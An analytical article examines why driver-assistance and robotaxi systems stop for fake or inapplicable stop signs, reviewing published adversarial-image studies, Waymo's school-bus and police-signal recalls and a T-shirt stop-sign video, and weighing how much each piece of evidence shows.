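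Codes would be of little use until nearly every stop sign had one. A car that ignored signs without codes would run any old signs that remained and any newer ones whose codes were covered by snow or graffiti. It would also have to obey the hand-held signs at roadworks, which have no fixed location to check. For years, a missing code would not show that a sign was fake, and a car would still have to decide whether to stop for a picture on a billboard. A valid code would mainly confirm signs that the car should already be stopping for.

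Federal rules would slow the introduction further. FHWA prohibits traffic control devices that are not in its manual unless they go through its procedures for changes, trials or interim approval. An earlier edition of the manual allowed bar codes in the border of a stop sign, but a code that small would be unreadable at braking distance. The agency responsible for a public road has to apply for a trial there, so Tesla could not start one by itself. Several agencies may apply jointly to test the same device, so a carmaker's partners could try it in more than one city or state.

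## Experiments with advertisements altered to show or resemble a stop sign

In February 2021, two months before Weedman posted about his billboard, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel published an experiment in which a Tesla stopped for a stop sign they had inserted into a video advertisement. The sign appeared for about half a second, whereas the one on Weedman's billboard was permanent. Other researchers have designed logos and patterns that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people do not. Because the experimenters control what the car is shown, they can be surer of the cause than an owner who films an unexpected stop.

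### A stop sign in a McDonald's advertisement

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, describe driving a Tesla Model X along a campus road with Autopilot on. Partway along, they had set up a 42-inch television to stand in for a digital billboard, because they did not intend to hack a real one. The television played a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube, to which they had added a stop sign in the upper left corner for nine consecutive frames. The car detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

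The paper describes one run and does not give the total number of runs, the car's speed or its distance from the screen. It also does not mention driving past the unaltered advertisement, which would have helped rule out the television itself or something else at that spot as the cause. The added sign is still by far the most likely cause. One described success shows that the error can happen but does not establish how reliably it happens.

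The published display times are also inconsistent. The researchers equate nine frames with 500 milliseconds, which implies a video speed of 18 frames per second. At the more usual 24 or 30, nine frames would last 375 or 300 milliseconds. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues' project page, *Phantom of the ADAS*, gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla, but that figure may belong to another device, the Mobileye 630 camera. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, reports that an eighth of a second, or 125 milliseconds, fooled the Mobileye, while 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla.

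The picture was smaller than a real stop sign, since a widescreen 42-inch television is only about 52 cm high and a standard stop sign is 30 inches (76 cm). The car evidently did not reject it for being too small. The researchers told Wired that the method would adapt easily to a highway billboard, but they did not try one, and the result may not hold for a large picture far from the road.

Tesla told the researchers by email that Autopilot is only for a fully attentive driver who has their hands on the wheel and is ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, objected that people do not use it that way. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye answered Wired's request for comment.

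Mobileye and Tesla had already responded to the group's earlier experiments with projected images. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, the researchers said Mobileye had told them there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because the system had seen an image of a street sign and that was good enough. This defence is reasonable for a device that only warns the driver, but would be poor for a car that brakes by itself. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to use an experimental stop-sign function. Tesla had released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control to customers by the time of the McDonald's test, so that objection probably no longer applied.

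Charlie Miller, a security engineer at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that the method would not work on most truly autonomous cars, because lidar measures distance and is not affected by a changed picture. His argument is convincing for a pedestrian projected onto a road, where lidar would detect only flat asphalt, but less so for a stop sign on a billboard, where it would detect a solid, flat surface, as it would at a real sign. The software could distinguish the billboard's large rectangle from an octagon, but only if its developers had programmed it to check. The Ben-Gurion group did not test a car with lidar.

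### Why half a second can be enough

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives 20 frames per second as a common camera rate. At that rate, a camera captures about eight frames in 0.42 seconds and two or three in an eighth of a second, which gives a rough estimate of how many frames the Tesla and the Mobileye needed. Neither company has published a figure. The Ben-Gurion group also timed the Tesla under easy conditions, with a projector and a white screen two metres in front of the car.

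Software that required two seconds of steady detection would ignore such brief pictures, but a car at 35 mph would travel 31 m in that time, about half the distance it needs for a gentle stop.

Detectors also miss real signs in some frames. If a detector finds a real stop sign in 80 per cent of frames and its misses are independent, it will find the sign in all of ten consecutive frames only about 11 per cent of the time. A rule that required ten detections in a row would make the car respond late to many real signs, so developers have good reason to accept a sign after a few frames.

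### Signs that a car remembers after they disappear

A car also needs to keep a record of signs that its cameras no longer detect. A truck may block a sign, and a roadside sign leaves the forward camera's frame before the car reaches it. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep detected signs in memory for much longer.

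The researchers tested four recent cars from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. They do not say which car gave which result. They parked each car, showed it a traffic sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the car's display. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory after a minute. These cars seem to store the sign's type and location until they pass that spot, however long that takes.

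Wang and colleagues say that commercial systems commonly keep signs in memory, but their results support this less well for stop signs than for speed-limit signs. Only two of the four cars recognised stop signs, and only one of those kept them in memory. The other failed to do so in all 18 trials. The researchers monitored only the display, so they did not establish that a car would brake for a sign it held only in memory.

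The McDonald's test suggests that the Model X kept braking after the stop sign vanished. No car can stop from normal driving speed in the half second the sign was shown, so the car must have continued braking afterward unless the advertisement repeated. It may simply have completed a stop it had already begun, which would not require storing the sign's location.

If a car stores its detections, a detector that only occasionally mistakes a picture for a stop sign can still cause a false stop. If the car has *m* separate chances to accept the picture as a sign, and accepts it with probability *p* each time, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *p* = 0.2 and *m* = 5, that is 67 per cent. To miss a real sign, the car has to fail at every chance. Wang and colleagues estimate *m* as *d*/*vt*, where *d* is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, *v*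 is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store a detection. A slower car therefore has more chances to mistake a billboard for a sign. If *d* is 50 m and *t* is one second, a car has about three chances at 35 mph and six at half that speed.

The formula probably overstates the danger. It treats the chances as independent, but glare or an awkward angle that makes the detector reject a picture at one moment will often make it reject the picture at the next. It also counts a sign that the car accepts from 5 m away, when it may be too late to stop.

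### Logos altered to be read as traffic signs

In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) tried to make images that a machine would read as a traffic sign and a person would not. The stop sign in the McDonald's advertisement, by contrast, would have been recognisable to anyone who noticed it. Researchers already knew that small, calculated changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. Most had started with the kinds of picture the network had learned from, such as real traffic signs, but Sitawarin and colleagues started with company logos and blank signs.

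The researchers exploited the fact that a network assigns a label even to objects it has not learned, a weakness that may also explain the Burger King error. They altered each logo just enough to make the network label it as a sign of their choice, and made sure that this still worked when the brightness, angle and size changed.

Researchers tested seven logos on their own recognition system, which detected circular shapes and sorted them into 43 types of German traffic sign. It classified 98.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. When the researchers varied the unaltered logos in 100 random ways, the system's scores were low on average and its classifications kept changing. It classified the altered logos consistently and with high confidence. In drive-by tests with a camera on a vehicle, the researchers report success rates above 90 per cent. They had full knowledge of the network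 they were trying to fool, which nobody outside a carmaker would normally have.

Sitawarin and colleagues thought that unaltered logos would cause little trouble because software can discard results that score low or keep changing. The Burger King sign is probably a counterexample, since Tesla's software apparently identified it as a stop sign repeatedly. The researchers' own tests with blank signs also weaken the argument. The system gave these plain coloured discs high scores, although the type of sign it identified depended on the angle and the light.

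Success against a research system is weak evidence that an attack will work on commercial cars. When Wang and colleagues put stickers on real signs to hide them from the four cars they tested, 28 of the 30 combinations of sticker design, sign and car had no effect. The researchers who developed those methods had reported an average success rate of 52 per cent on detectors the methods were not designed for. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, but their formula implies that showing a car a false sign should work more often than hiding a real one.

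### Generated patterns and two commercial cars

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce patterns that look like logos or street art, some containing pandas or robots, which they printed on posters 60 cm square. Its overall success rate of 83.3 per cent is an average over camera frames, and the results for stop signs and for actual cars come from separate tests.

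| Test | Sign imitated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage in sunshine | Stop | 85.4% of frames |
| Camera footage under cloud | Stop | 74.7% of frames |
| Camera footage at night | Stop | 47.8% of frames |
| Drives past a poster in two commercial cars | 5 km/h limit; children crossing | 97% success |
| Simulated drives | Stop | Car stopped in 10 of 10 |

The 97 per cent result is the most striking because the researchers had no access to the cars' software. But they did not test an imitation stop sign on either car, and one of the two could not recognise stop signs at all. Someone in the back seat watched for the false sign to appear on the display, so the drives do not show that either car would have braked.

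In the simulation, the car stopped every time for the new pattern and never for an older design that both research groups call SIB. Wang and colleagues had used their formula to calculate that SIB should succeed 64 per cent of the time against detectors it was not designed for. The two results come from different systems, but Ma and colleagues say the simulated car recognised SIB only at short range, too late to affect its driving, which fits the formula's weakness. Yet Ma and colleagues also rely on sign memory when they claim that their night-time rate of 47.8 per cent could become 100 per cent in a complete system. Wang and colleagues found this memory for stop signs in one of two cars.

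The patterns were more conspicuous than the success rates might suggest. Ma and colleagues questioned 121 people, of whom 21 per cent thought that the pattern contained a real stop sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. Only 41 per cent thought it was an image they might see in daily life, so many people would find such a poster odd, even if few would stop for it.

In another test, Ma and colleagues removed one feature of a stop sign at a time from the image generator's instructions. Without the lettering, only 19 per cent of people's answers identified the result as a stop sign, but the detector still did so in 82 per cent of images. The detector's rate fell to 62 per cent without the octagonal shape and to 69 per cent without the red colour. These results give only weak support to the idea that a round red restaurant sign could pass as a stop sign despite having the wrong word,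 because the researchers had optimised every image to fool a detector, and 54 per cent succeeded even with all the features removed.

### Brief stop signs in ordinary advertisements

In the McDonald's test, another Tesla stopped for a stop sign on an advertising display, which strengthens the case that a picture stopped Weedman's car. The test also suggests that an advertiser could cause a false stop by accident, with a street scene that includes a stop sign for half a second. Drivers would struggle to explain such a stop, because a digital billboard would probably be showing something else by the time they went back to find it, as Weedman did with his. Some unexplained braking may have this cause, though no documented case shows it.

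Deliberate interference is no better documented. The Ben-Gurion researchers told Threatpost in 2020 that nobody had yet encountered such an attack outside their experiments. Neither their tests nor those of Ma and colleagues can show how often cars stop for advertisements by accident, because both groups chose images they expected to work. To measure that, someone would have to drive many cars past many ordinary billboards and count the false stops.

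## Stop signs on trucks and school buses

Drivers can ignore a stop sign on a truck, whether it is a picture, a metal sign being carried as cargo, or one bolted to the tailgate. They must obey the stop arm on the side of a school bus, but only while it is extended. An object detector may label all of these "stop sign", so software that filters out the ones on trucks may also remove stop arms.

### Graphics on the back of a truck

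Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a truck with graphics resembling stop signs printed on its rear. They write that the graphics made an autonomous vehicle halt in flowing traffic. The truck is one of 12 cases they collected to test whether language models could recognise scenes that mislead cars.

The original incident is hard to trace because the paper does not name the car, the place or the date, and none of its references is an obvious report of the event. It is also unclear whether the truck displayed pictures of stop signs or red shapes that only looked similar. Pictures would make this the same mistake Weedman's car made at the billboard, while similar shapes would make it closer to the Burger King error.

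Loukas and colleagues say their cases come from public reports of real failures, but they describe some of them only as possible failures. For example, they write that a car covered with an advertisement showing cyclists could mislead a system. They make a stronger claim about the stop for the truck, which they say happened, but nobody can check this without the original report.

Loukas and colleagues also describe a maintenance truck carrying unlit traffic lights, which they say led to premature stops. In June 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of a very similar case. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* describes a Model 3 travelling at about 80 mph behind a truck full of traffic lights, while the car's touchscreen showed a constant stream of lights flying out of the truck and over the car. According to Futurism's *Who put all these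 traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the car never seemed to brake for them. Loukas and colleagues may have meant a different truck, but if they meant this one, their account of its effect is wrong, and their account of the stop-sign truck may also be unreliable.

### Real signs on a moving vehicle

A metal stop sign on a truck is harder to reject by its appearance than a picture of one. It has the right size and colours, and lidar would measure a real octagon. Software has to detect that the sign is in the wrong place or moving.

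Tesla North's *Video Shows How Tesla Autopilot Handles a Moving Stop Sign* describes a May 2020 video that Fred Hassen posted on Twitter, in which a Tesla follows a vehicle with a stop sign attached to its rear. The article says the system distinguished this sign from a real stop sign, but does not explain how. The software may have detected that the sign was moving. It may also have relied on map data, which Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control also uses. Or the detector may have missed the sign. One drive isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, and a second drive past the same vehicle when parked would have helped.

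The 2021 video suggests that Tesla's software did not treat all carried objects as moving. The screen showed a stream of traffic lights, as one would expect if the software gave each detected light a fixed position on the road. As the truck carried the real lights forward, the software would detect them again a little further on, while the car drove past the positions already recorded. The car did not brake, so either a later step rejected the lights or the owner had not switched on the stopping feature. That feature also slows the car for unlit traffic lights, so the lights being off would not explain why the car did not brake.

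### How motion gives a carried sign away

A car travelling at speed *v* approaches a roadside sign at that speed. If the sign is on a vehicle ahead moving in the same direction at speed *u*, the gap shrinks at *v* − *u*. The car measures its own speed, so it can calculate *u* from how quickly the gap shrinks and ignore any sign for which *u* is well above zero.

The table uses the same illustrative camera as the billboard example. The car is travelling at 35 mph. The sign is 0.75 m wide and starts 30 m away, where it appears 50 pixels wide.

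| Where the sign is | Distance one second later | Width in the image one second later |
|---|---|---|
| On a post at the roadside | 14.4 m | 104 pixels |
| On a truck moving at 35 mph | 30 m | 50 pixels |
| On a truck moving at 25 mph | 25.5 m | 59 pixels |
| On a truck moving at 5 mph | 16.6 m | 90 pixels |
| On a parked truck | 14.4 m | 104 pixels |

This calculation requires a reliable distance to the truck. The software can measure it with radar or lidar, if the car has them, or estimate it from the sign's assumed width. The method that identified the oversized billboard does not work here because it calculates distance from the sign's growth alone, which assumes that the sign is stationary. If the sign did not grow, this method would place it infinitely far away. The car would then correctly ignore the sign, but only because it had misjudged the distance.

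Braking also reveals that a sign is on a moving vehicle. Suppose the car mistakes the sign on the 35-mph truck for a roadside sign and slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared. After two seconds, a roadside sign would be less than 3 m away, but the truck's sign is 34 m away and has shrunk to 44 pixels. A fixed sign can't get further away as the car drives towards it, so the software could cancel the stop. But by then the car has slowed to about 26 mph for no reason that the driver behind can see.

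The test fails when the truck is parked, because its sign then approaches the car exactly as a roadside sign does, as the table shows. A delivery truck at the kerb also puts the sign roughly where a real one would stand. The car's own lane may be clear, in which case the car has no other reason to stop.

When a truck with a stop sign on it is waiting in traffic, the danger depends on which lane the car is in. A car behind the truck has to stop anyway, and the sign leaves with the truck. But if the truck is in a turning lane and the next lane is clear, a car in the clear lane may stop for the sign. Software could avoid this by recording that the sign arrived on a moving truck, if the car was close enough to detect the movement. However, Wang and colleagues found that some cars store a sign's location for at least a minute, and such a car might react to a sign after the truck has carried it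 away.

### When a school bus's stop arm applies

In the United States, state law decides when drivers must stop for a school bus, while Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 131 governs the bus's stop arm. The standard requires a red octagon at least 45 cm wide on the left side of the bus. The arm normally extends automatically when the red warning lamps come on. Driving past a bus with its lamps active and its arm out is a violation in all 50 states, according to Wilkins in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. The rule usually covers traffic in both directions, though many states exempt drivers on the far side of a divided road.

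A driver at an ordinary stop sign can go once the way is clear, but a driver stopped for a school bus with its stop arm extended has to wait until the bus turns off its signals, even if the road looks clear. Software that correctly detects the stop arm and determines that it applies can still move the vehicle off illegally if it treats the arm as an ordinary stop sign.

When a school bus's stop arm is folded, it lies flat against the bus. A car that obeyed a folded arm would stop needlessly beside buses in ordinary traffic, but ignoring an extended one could mean driving into children crossing the road. The octagon is identical in both positions, so the detector's label doesn't show whether the car should stop. Tesla knew of the problem by 2020. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision company's summary of a talk by Tesla's Andrej Karpathy, lists signs that are not always active, including those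 on school buses, on swinging gates and in the hands of road workers.

From behind a bus, the angle of the stop sign is a good clue to whether it is extended. To a camera 30 m back and 2 m to the side, an extended 45 cm octagon is 30 pixels wide and a folded one only about 2. From a side street on the bus's left, the folded sign faces the car and the extended one is edge-on, so a car that relied only on detecting an octagon would stop for the folded sign and miss the extended one. The sign's size can also mislead. Software that assumed every stop sign was 75 cm wide would judge a 45 cm sign 30 m away to be 50 m away, and the car might stop too late.

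The lamps are a better guide to whether the signals are active, but they flash, so a single frame may show a lamp while it is off. The car has to detect the lamps over a long enough period to recognise the flashing, and at 35 mph it travels almost 16 m each second. The bus's motion is little help, because a stationary bus may be waiting at a red light rather than loading children.

False stops at folded stop arms are therefore plausible, but the investigations and press reports on Waymo's school-bus incidents do not describe any. These sources concern cars that failed to stop, so they would be unlikely to mention false stops. Austin's bus cameras, which supplied many of the recorded incidents, record vehicles that pass a bus illegally. They would not record a robotaxi that waited unnecessarily beside a folded arm. In a supervised car, the driver would probably press the accelerator.

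### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Investigators have also documented the opposite error, in which a car passes a real stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta, on the right of a stopped school bus. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes what followed. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to children getting off, then passed the extended stop arm. The bus would have hidden the arm from the side street, but the car should have been able to detect the arm after rounding the front. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October.

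Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

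The car therefore responded correctly to the bus at first, but another rule then wrongly overrode the requirement to wait. Waymo changed this priority in an update that reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so the December recall required no further work on them.

This explanation may not cover every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. By 24 November, Austin's school district alone had documented 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator to Waymo (Topka, 2025). Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some had not stopped at all. A car that never stopped does not fit Waymo's explanation well, unless the fault occurred while the car was still slowing.

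The violations also continued after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. Waymo told the station it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests it was working on how its cars recognised the lamps as well as on when they moved off.

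The incident on 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was driving towards a bus that was loading students on a four-lane street in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

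Remote staff can free a robotaxi that has stopped for a stop sign on a billboard, but in this case a remote assistant released a Waymo that was right to wait for a school bus. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary findings do not explain why the assistant answered no. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, which may have made it look as if the bus's signals were off.

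Human drivers pass school buses far more often in total. FOX 7 Austin reports that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds. Waymo claims that its cars are safer around school buses than people are, but testing this would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and neither the company nor the district gives those figures in these reports. The district's police compared repeat offences instead, saying that about 98 per cent of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive another, whereas Waymo's fleet kept repeating the offence. Cars running the same software can all repeat an error until the company corrects it, while fining one person does not change how others drive.

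The federal investigations are unfinished. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the safety board's investigation could take 12 to 14 months, and the board's preliminary findings give no probable cause. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. The regulator said that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported the update complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of the period.

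### The risk of ignoring every sign on a vehicle

A carmaker could prevent false stops behind trucks by programming its cars to ignore any stop sign attached to a vehicle. Unlike the motion test, this would also work for parked trucks. But the car would also ignore every extended stop arm on a school bus. It would then have only one of its two main signals, the lamps, and no backup if glare or a bad angle hid them.

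As far as the federal documents show, such a rule did not cause Waymo's failures. In the cases behind the recall, the cars responded to the bus but then set off too soon. Claims Journal describes an incident in Austin in which a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. A car that ignored stop arms and missed the lamps might not even slow down.

An exception for school buses would make the rule safer, but the software would have to recognise the bus before it could respond to the arm. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If the software mistook the bus for an ordinary truck in one encounter in a thousand, this would happen at least once in a typical week, and the car would ignore the arm if it was out. The Austin car had stopped on the opposite side of the road from a bus with flashing lights, but still needed to ask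 whether it was a school bus with active signals.

It would be safer for a car to ignore a stop sign on a vehicle only after it has identified the vehicle as something other than a school bus, or has established that the bus's lamps are off and its arm is folded. The car would still stop for some trucks when it was unsure. Those stops would also be risky, particularly in fast traffic, but if the vehicle is stationary beside the road, the car could often slow down and gather more evidence instead of stopping completely.

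## Stop signs printed on shirts and held by people

In 2024 Jason Carr, an electric-bike enthusiast who makes videos in Arizona, got several Waymo robotaxis to stop by showing them a stop sign printed on his T-shirt. A car can't safely ignore every stop sign on a person, because road workers direct traffic with handheld stop signs that drivers must obey.

### Carr's shirt

CarScoops reports that in his first video, Carr came out from behind parked cars and revealed the shirt, and Waymo's Jaguar I-Paces stopped. Jordan Mulach of the Australian site CarExpert adds that Carr stood near the edge of the road and that a car drove on once he walked away or hid the shirt.

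Some viewers objected that the cars might have stopped because Carr seemed to be stepping into traffic. He tried again from the pavement, and Mulach reports that the cars stopped in three of four attempts. Carr also wore the shirt at night, when the cars stopped only some of the time.

In one version of this story, two people stopped a car in three of four attempts. This is probably Carr's repeat, since the count is the same and no account gives a different place or date.

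It is unclear whether any of the four attempts took place at night. Mulach doesn't mention a night test, and CarScoops doesn't mention a car failing to stop by day. The one failure may therefore have happened at night, in which case every car shown the shirt in daylight stopped.

### How much the tests can show

Moving to the pavement only partly addressed the viewers' objection, because a person standing at the kerb facing the road may be about to cross, and a car might stop as a precaution whatever they are wearing. To show that the shirt caused the stop, Carr needed to stand in the same place and posture in a plain shirt. Neither account describes such a test.

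Hiding the shirt came closest to a control, because the person, the car and the street stayed the same. But if he hid it by turning his back or stepping away from the kerb, he also stopped looking like someone about to cross. The car had also already stopped, so this part of the test is better evidence of what kept it there than of what made it stop.

Four trials are also very few. At the 95 per cent confidence level, three stops in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. Even if Carr had also stood there four times in a plain shirt and no car had stopped, some doubt would have remained. If the shirt made no difference, all three stops would still fall among the four shirt trials one time in 14. With eight trials of each kind and six stops, all with the shirt, that chance would be one in 286.

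Carr also chose which attempts to post, and the reports give no speeds or distances. CarScoops calls the cars "autonomous test vehicles" but doesn't say whether anyone was at the wheel. An employee at the wheel could have done some of the braking. Waymo did not immediately respond to the site's request for comment and does not appear to have explained the behaviour since.

### A pedestrian, a stop sign or a road worker

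Carr thought the cars were mistaking him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, and CarScoops found this explanation reasonable. The cars could also have treated the print as an ordinary roadside stop sign, or reacted only to a person near the road, and they would behave differently in each case.

| Situation | Car reacts only to the person | Car treats the print as a roadside stop sign | Car treats Carr as a road worker |
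|---|---|---|---|
| Carr steps out from behind parked cars | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Carr stands on the pavement, shirt showing | Usually drives on | Stops | Stops |
| Car has stopped, shirt still showing | Waits only if he seems about to cross | Drives on when the way is clear | Waits |
| Darkness | Little change | Stops less reliably | Stops less reliably |
| Plain shirt, same place and posture | Same as with the printed shirt | Drives on | Drives on |

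A person can hold a Waymo in place without a stop sign. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who did so by standing in front of the car. That could explain Carr's first video. It is a less convincing explanation for the repeat, because robotaxis routinely pass people on pavements without stopping.

The mixed results of the night test also suggest that the print mattered. Waymo's cars have lidar, which supplies its own light and so detects a person about as well in the dark as by day, but only the cameras can detect the print on a shirt. Real traffic signs reflect headlight beams back towards the car, while an ordinary shirt scatters the light, so its print looks dim. CarScoops suggests this as the reason for the mixed results, but with so few attempts, the results could be due to chance.

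The cars' behaviour after stopping favours Carr's own theory. A car at a roadside stop sign only has to halt and check that the way is clear, so the cars should have driven off while the shirt was still in view. According to Mulach, they waited until the shirt was gone, as a driver would for a road worker. But if Carr showed the shirt for only a few seconds, the cars may not have had time to move off, and they could equally have taken it for an ordinary stop sign.

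The combination of the printed sign and the person most likely caused the stops. In many pictures of road workers, the sign overlaps the worker's body, so a network trained on them might classify a red octagon anywhere on or near a person as a real stop sign. According to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, the system mistook the shirt for a real traffic signal. However, the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and adds no evidence.

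### Signs in the hands of road workers

An American road worker's paddle is usually an octagonal sign on a handle, with "stop" on one face and "slow" on the other. The worker turns it to hold back or release traffic. Drivers must obey it just as they would a stop sign on a post, but the command can start or end at any moment, and maps can't show it in advance.

A Tesla stopped for a hand-held stop sign within days of the release of Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control. Tesla North's *Video Shows Tesla Stopping for Hand-Held Stop Sign at Construction Site* describes a clip that Fred Hassen posted on 28 April 2020. As his car approached a construction site, a worker held up a stop sign, and the car slowed to a full stop. The cameras probably detected the sign, since map data would not have included it.

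After stopping for a worker's sign, a car must also recognize when the worker is letting it go. Hassen's car did not have to do this, because in that version of the software the driver had to tell the car when to continue. The video also shows only one drive. Recognizing stop signs away from their usual posts helps a car stop for a road worker, but it would also make the car more likely to stop for a shirt.

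A robotaxi has to decide for itself when to drive on after a stop. Futurism describes a video in which a Waymo jerked to a halt at a construction site and did not turn left while a worker waved an arm and pointed a stop sign at it. In Futurism's view, a human driver would have followed the arm signal without trouble. A Reddit user defended the car, writing, "That is a big red stop sign".

The user has a point. If the worker was waving the car on, the paddle should have shown its "slow" face, and the two signals contradicted each other. Waiting was then safer, since the car risked causing a delay by waiting but could have met oncoming traffic in a single open lane by going. A human driver would probably assume the worker had forgotten to turn the sign, because people rarely wave at a car they want to stay stopped. Nobody outside Waymo knows which signal the software detected, or whether something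 else made the car hesitate.

According to Futurism, Waymo first demonstrated a car following a police officer's directions in early 2019, and the German inspection company TÜV SÜD later found that Waymo's programme for dealing with emergency services, including the response to officers' hand signals, met industry standards. That finding does not mean a car will interpret every gesture correctly, particularly when a sign contradicts it.

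### An officer's command that a Waymo did not keep

In November 2026, Waymo recalled the software of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to the summary of Waymo's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and the car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies mostly repackages other outlets' news, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic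 control* confirms that the car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer.

The car had recognised the signal and correctly treated it as one it had to obey, but it moved off while the signal still applied. Waymo's cars had done much the same beside school buses in the incidents that led to the 2025 recall.

To keep obeying an officer's command, the software must distinguish an officer who has left from one who is temporarily hidden. A 5 m car crossing at 20 mph hides a person for a little over half a second. At 10 mph, a 12 m bus hides them for about 2.7 seconds and a 21 m articulated truck for 4.7. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object after less than three seconds, so a slow truck, or two cars in a row, could make the software lose track of the officer. The reports do not include how long Waymo's software kept this officer in memory.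 Its lidar would have measured the vehicles in between, so in principle the software could have registered that its view was blocked and waited.

A car that remembered the command indefinitely could get stuck, because the officer may walk away while hidden behind a truck. The car would then need another reason to go, such as a signal from another officer or a clear view of the spot with nobody there. Carr's cars drove on when he hid the shirt. If they had treated him as a road worker and waited for him to wave them on, he could have stranded them by covering the shirt and walking off. But a car that treats the disappearance of a stop command as permission to go will sometimes leave too early, as the one in the May crash did.

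AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a corrected version in mid-September, and The Straits Times reports that it finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson called both recalls voluntary and "standard steps" in its approach to safety. None of these reports includes a test of the new software. On the day Waymo finished the update, one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a California freeway, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, but those officers were using their vehicles to direct traffic, not hand signals.

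A later incident is weak evidence that the update works. On 20 November, a Waymo in Phoenix encountered officers at a crash scene. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, the company says the car inched forward after police tape fell in front of it, and stopped when an officer stepped into its path and signalled it to stop. The station says the car drove through the tape. Even if Waymo's account is right, the car would presumably have stopped for anyone standing in its path, so the incident has the same weakness as Carr's first video. An officer signalling from the roadside would have been a better test.

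### Telling authority from decoration

Human drivers rarely check whether someone has the right to direct traffic. They judge by the person's clothes and actions, and by what is happening on the road. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes driving as both social behaviour and a set of rules, and asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light.

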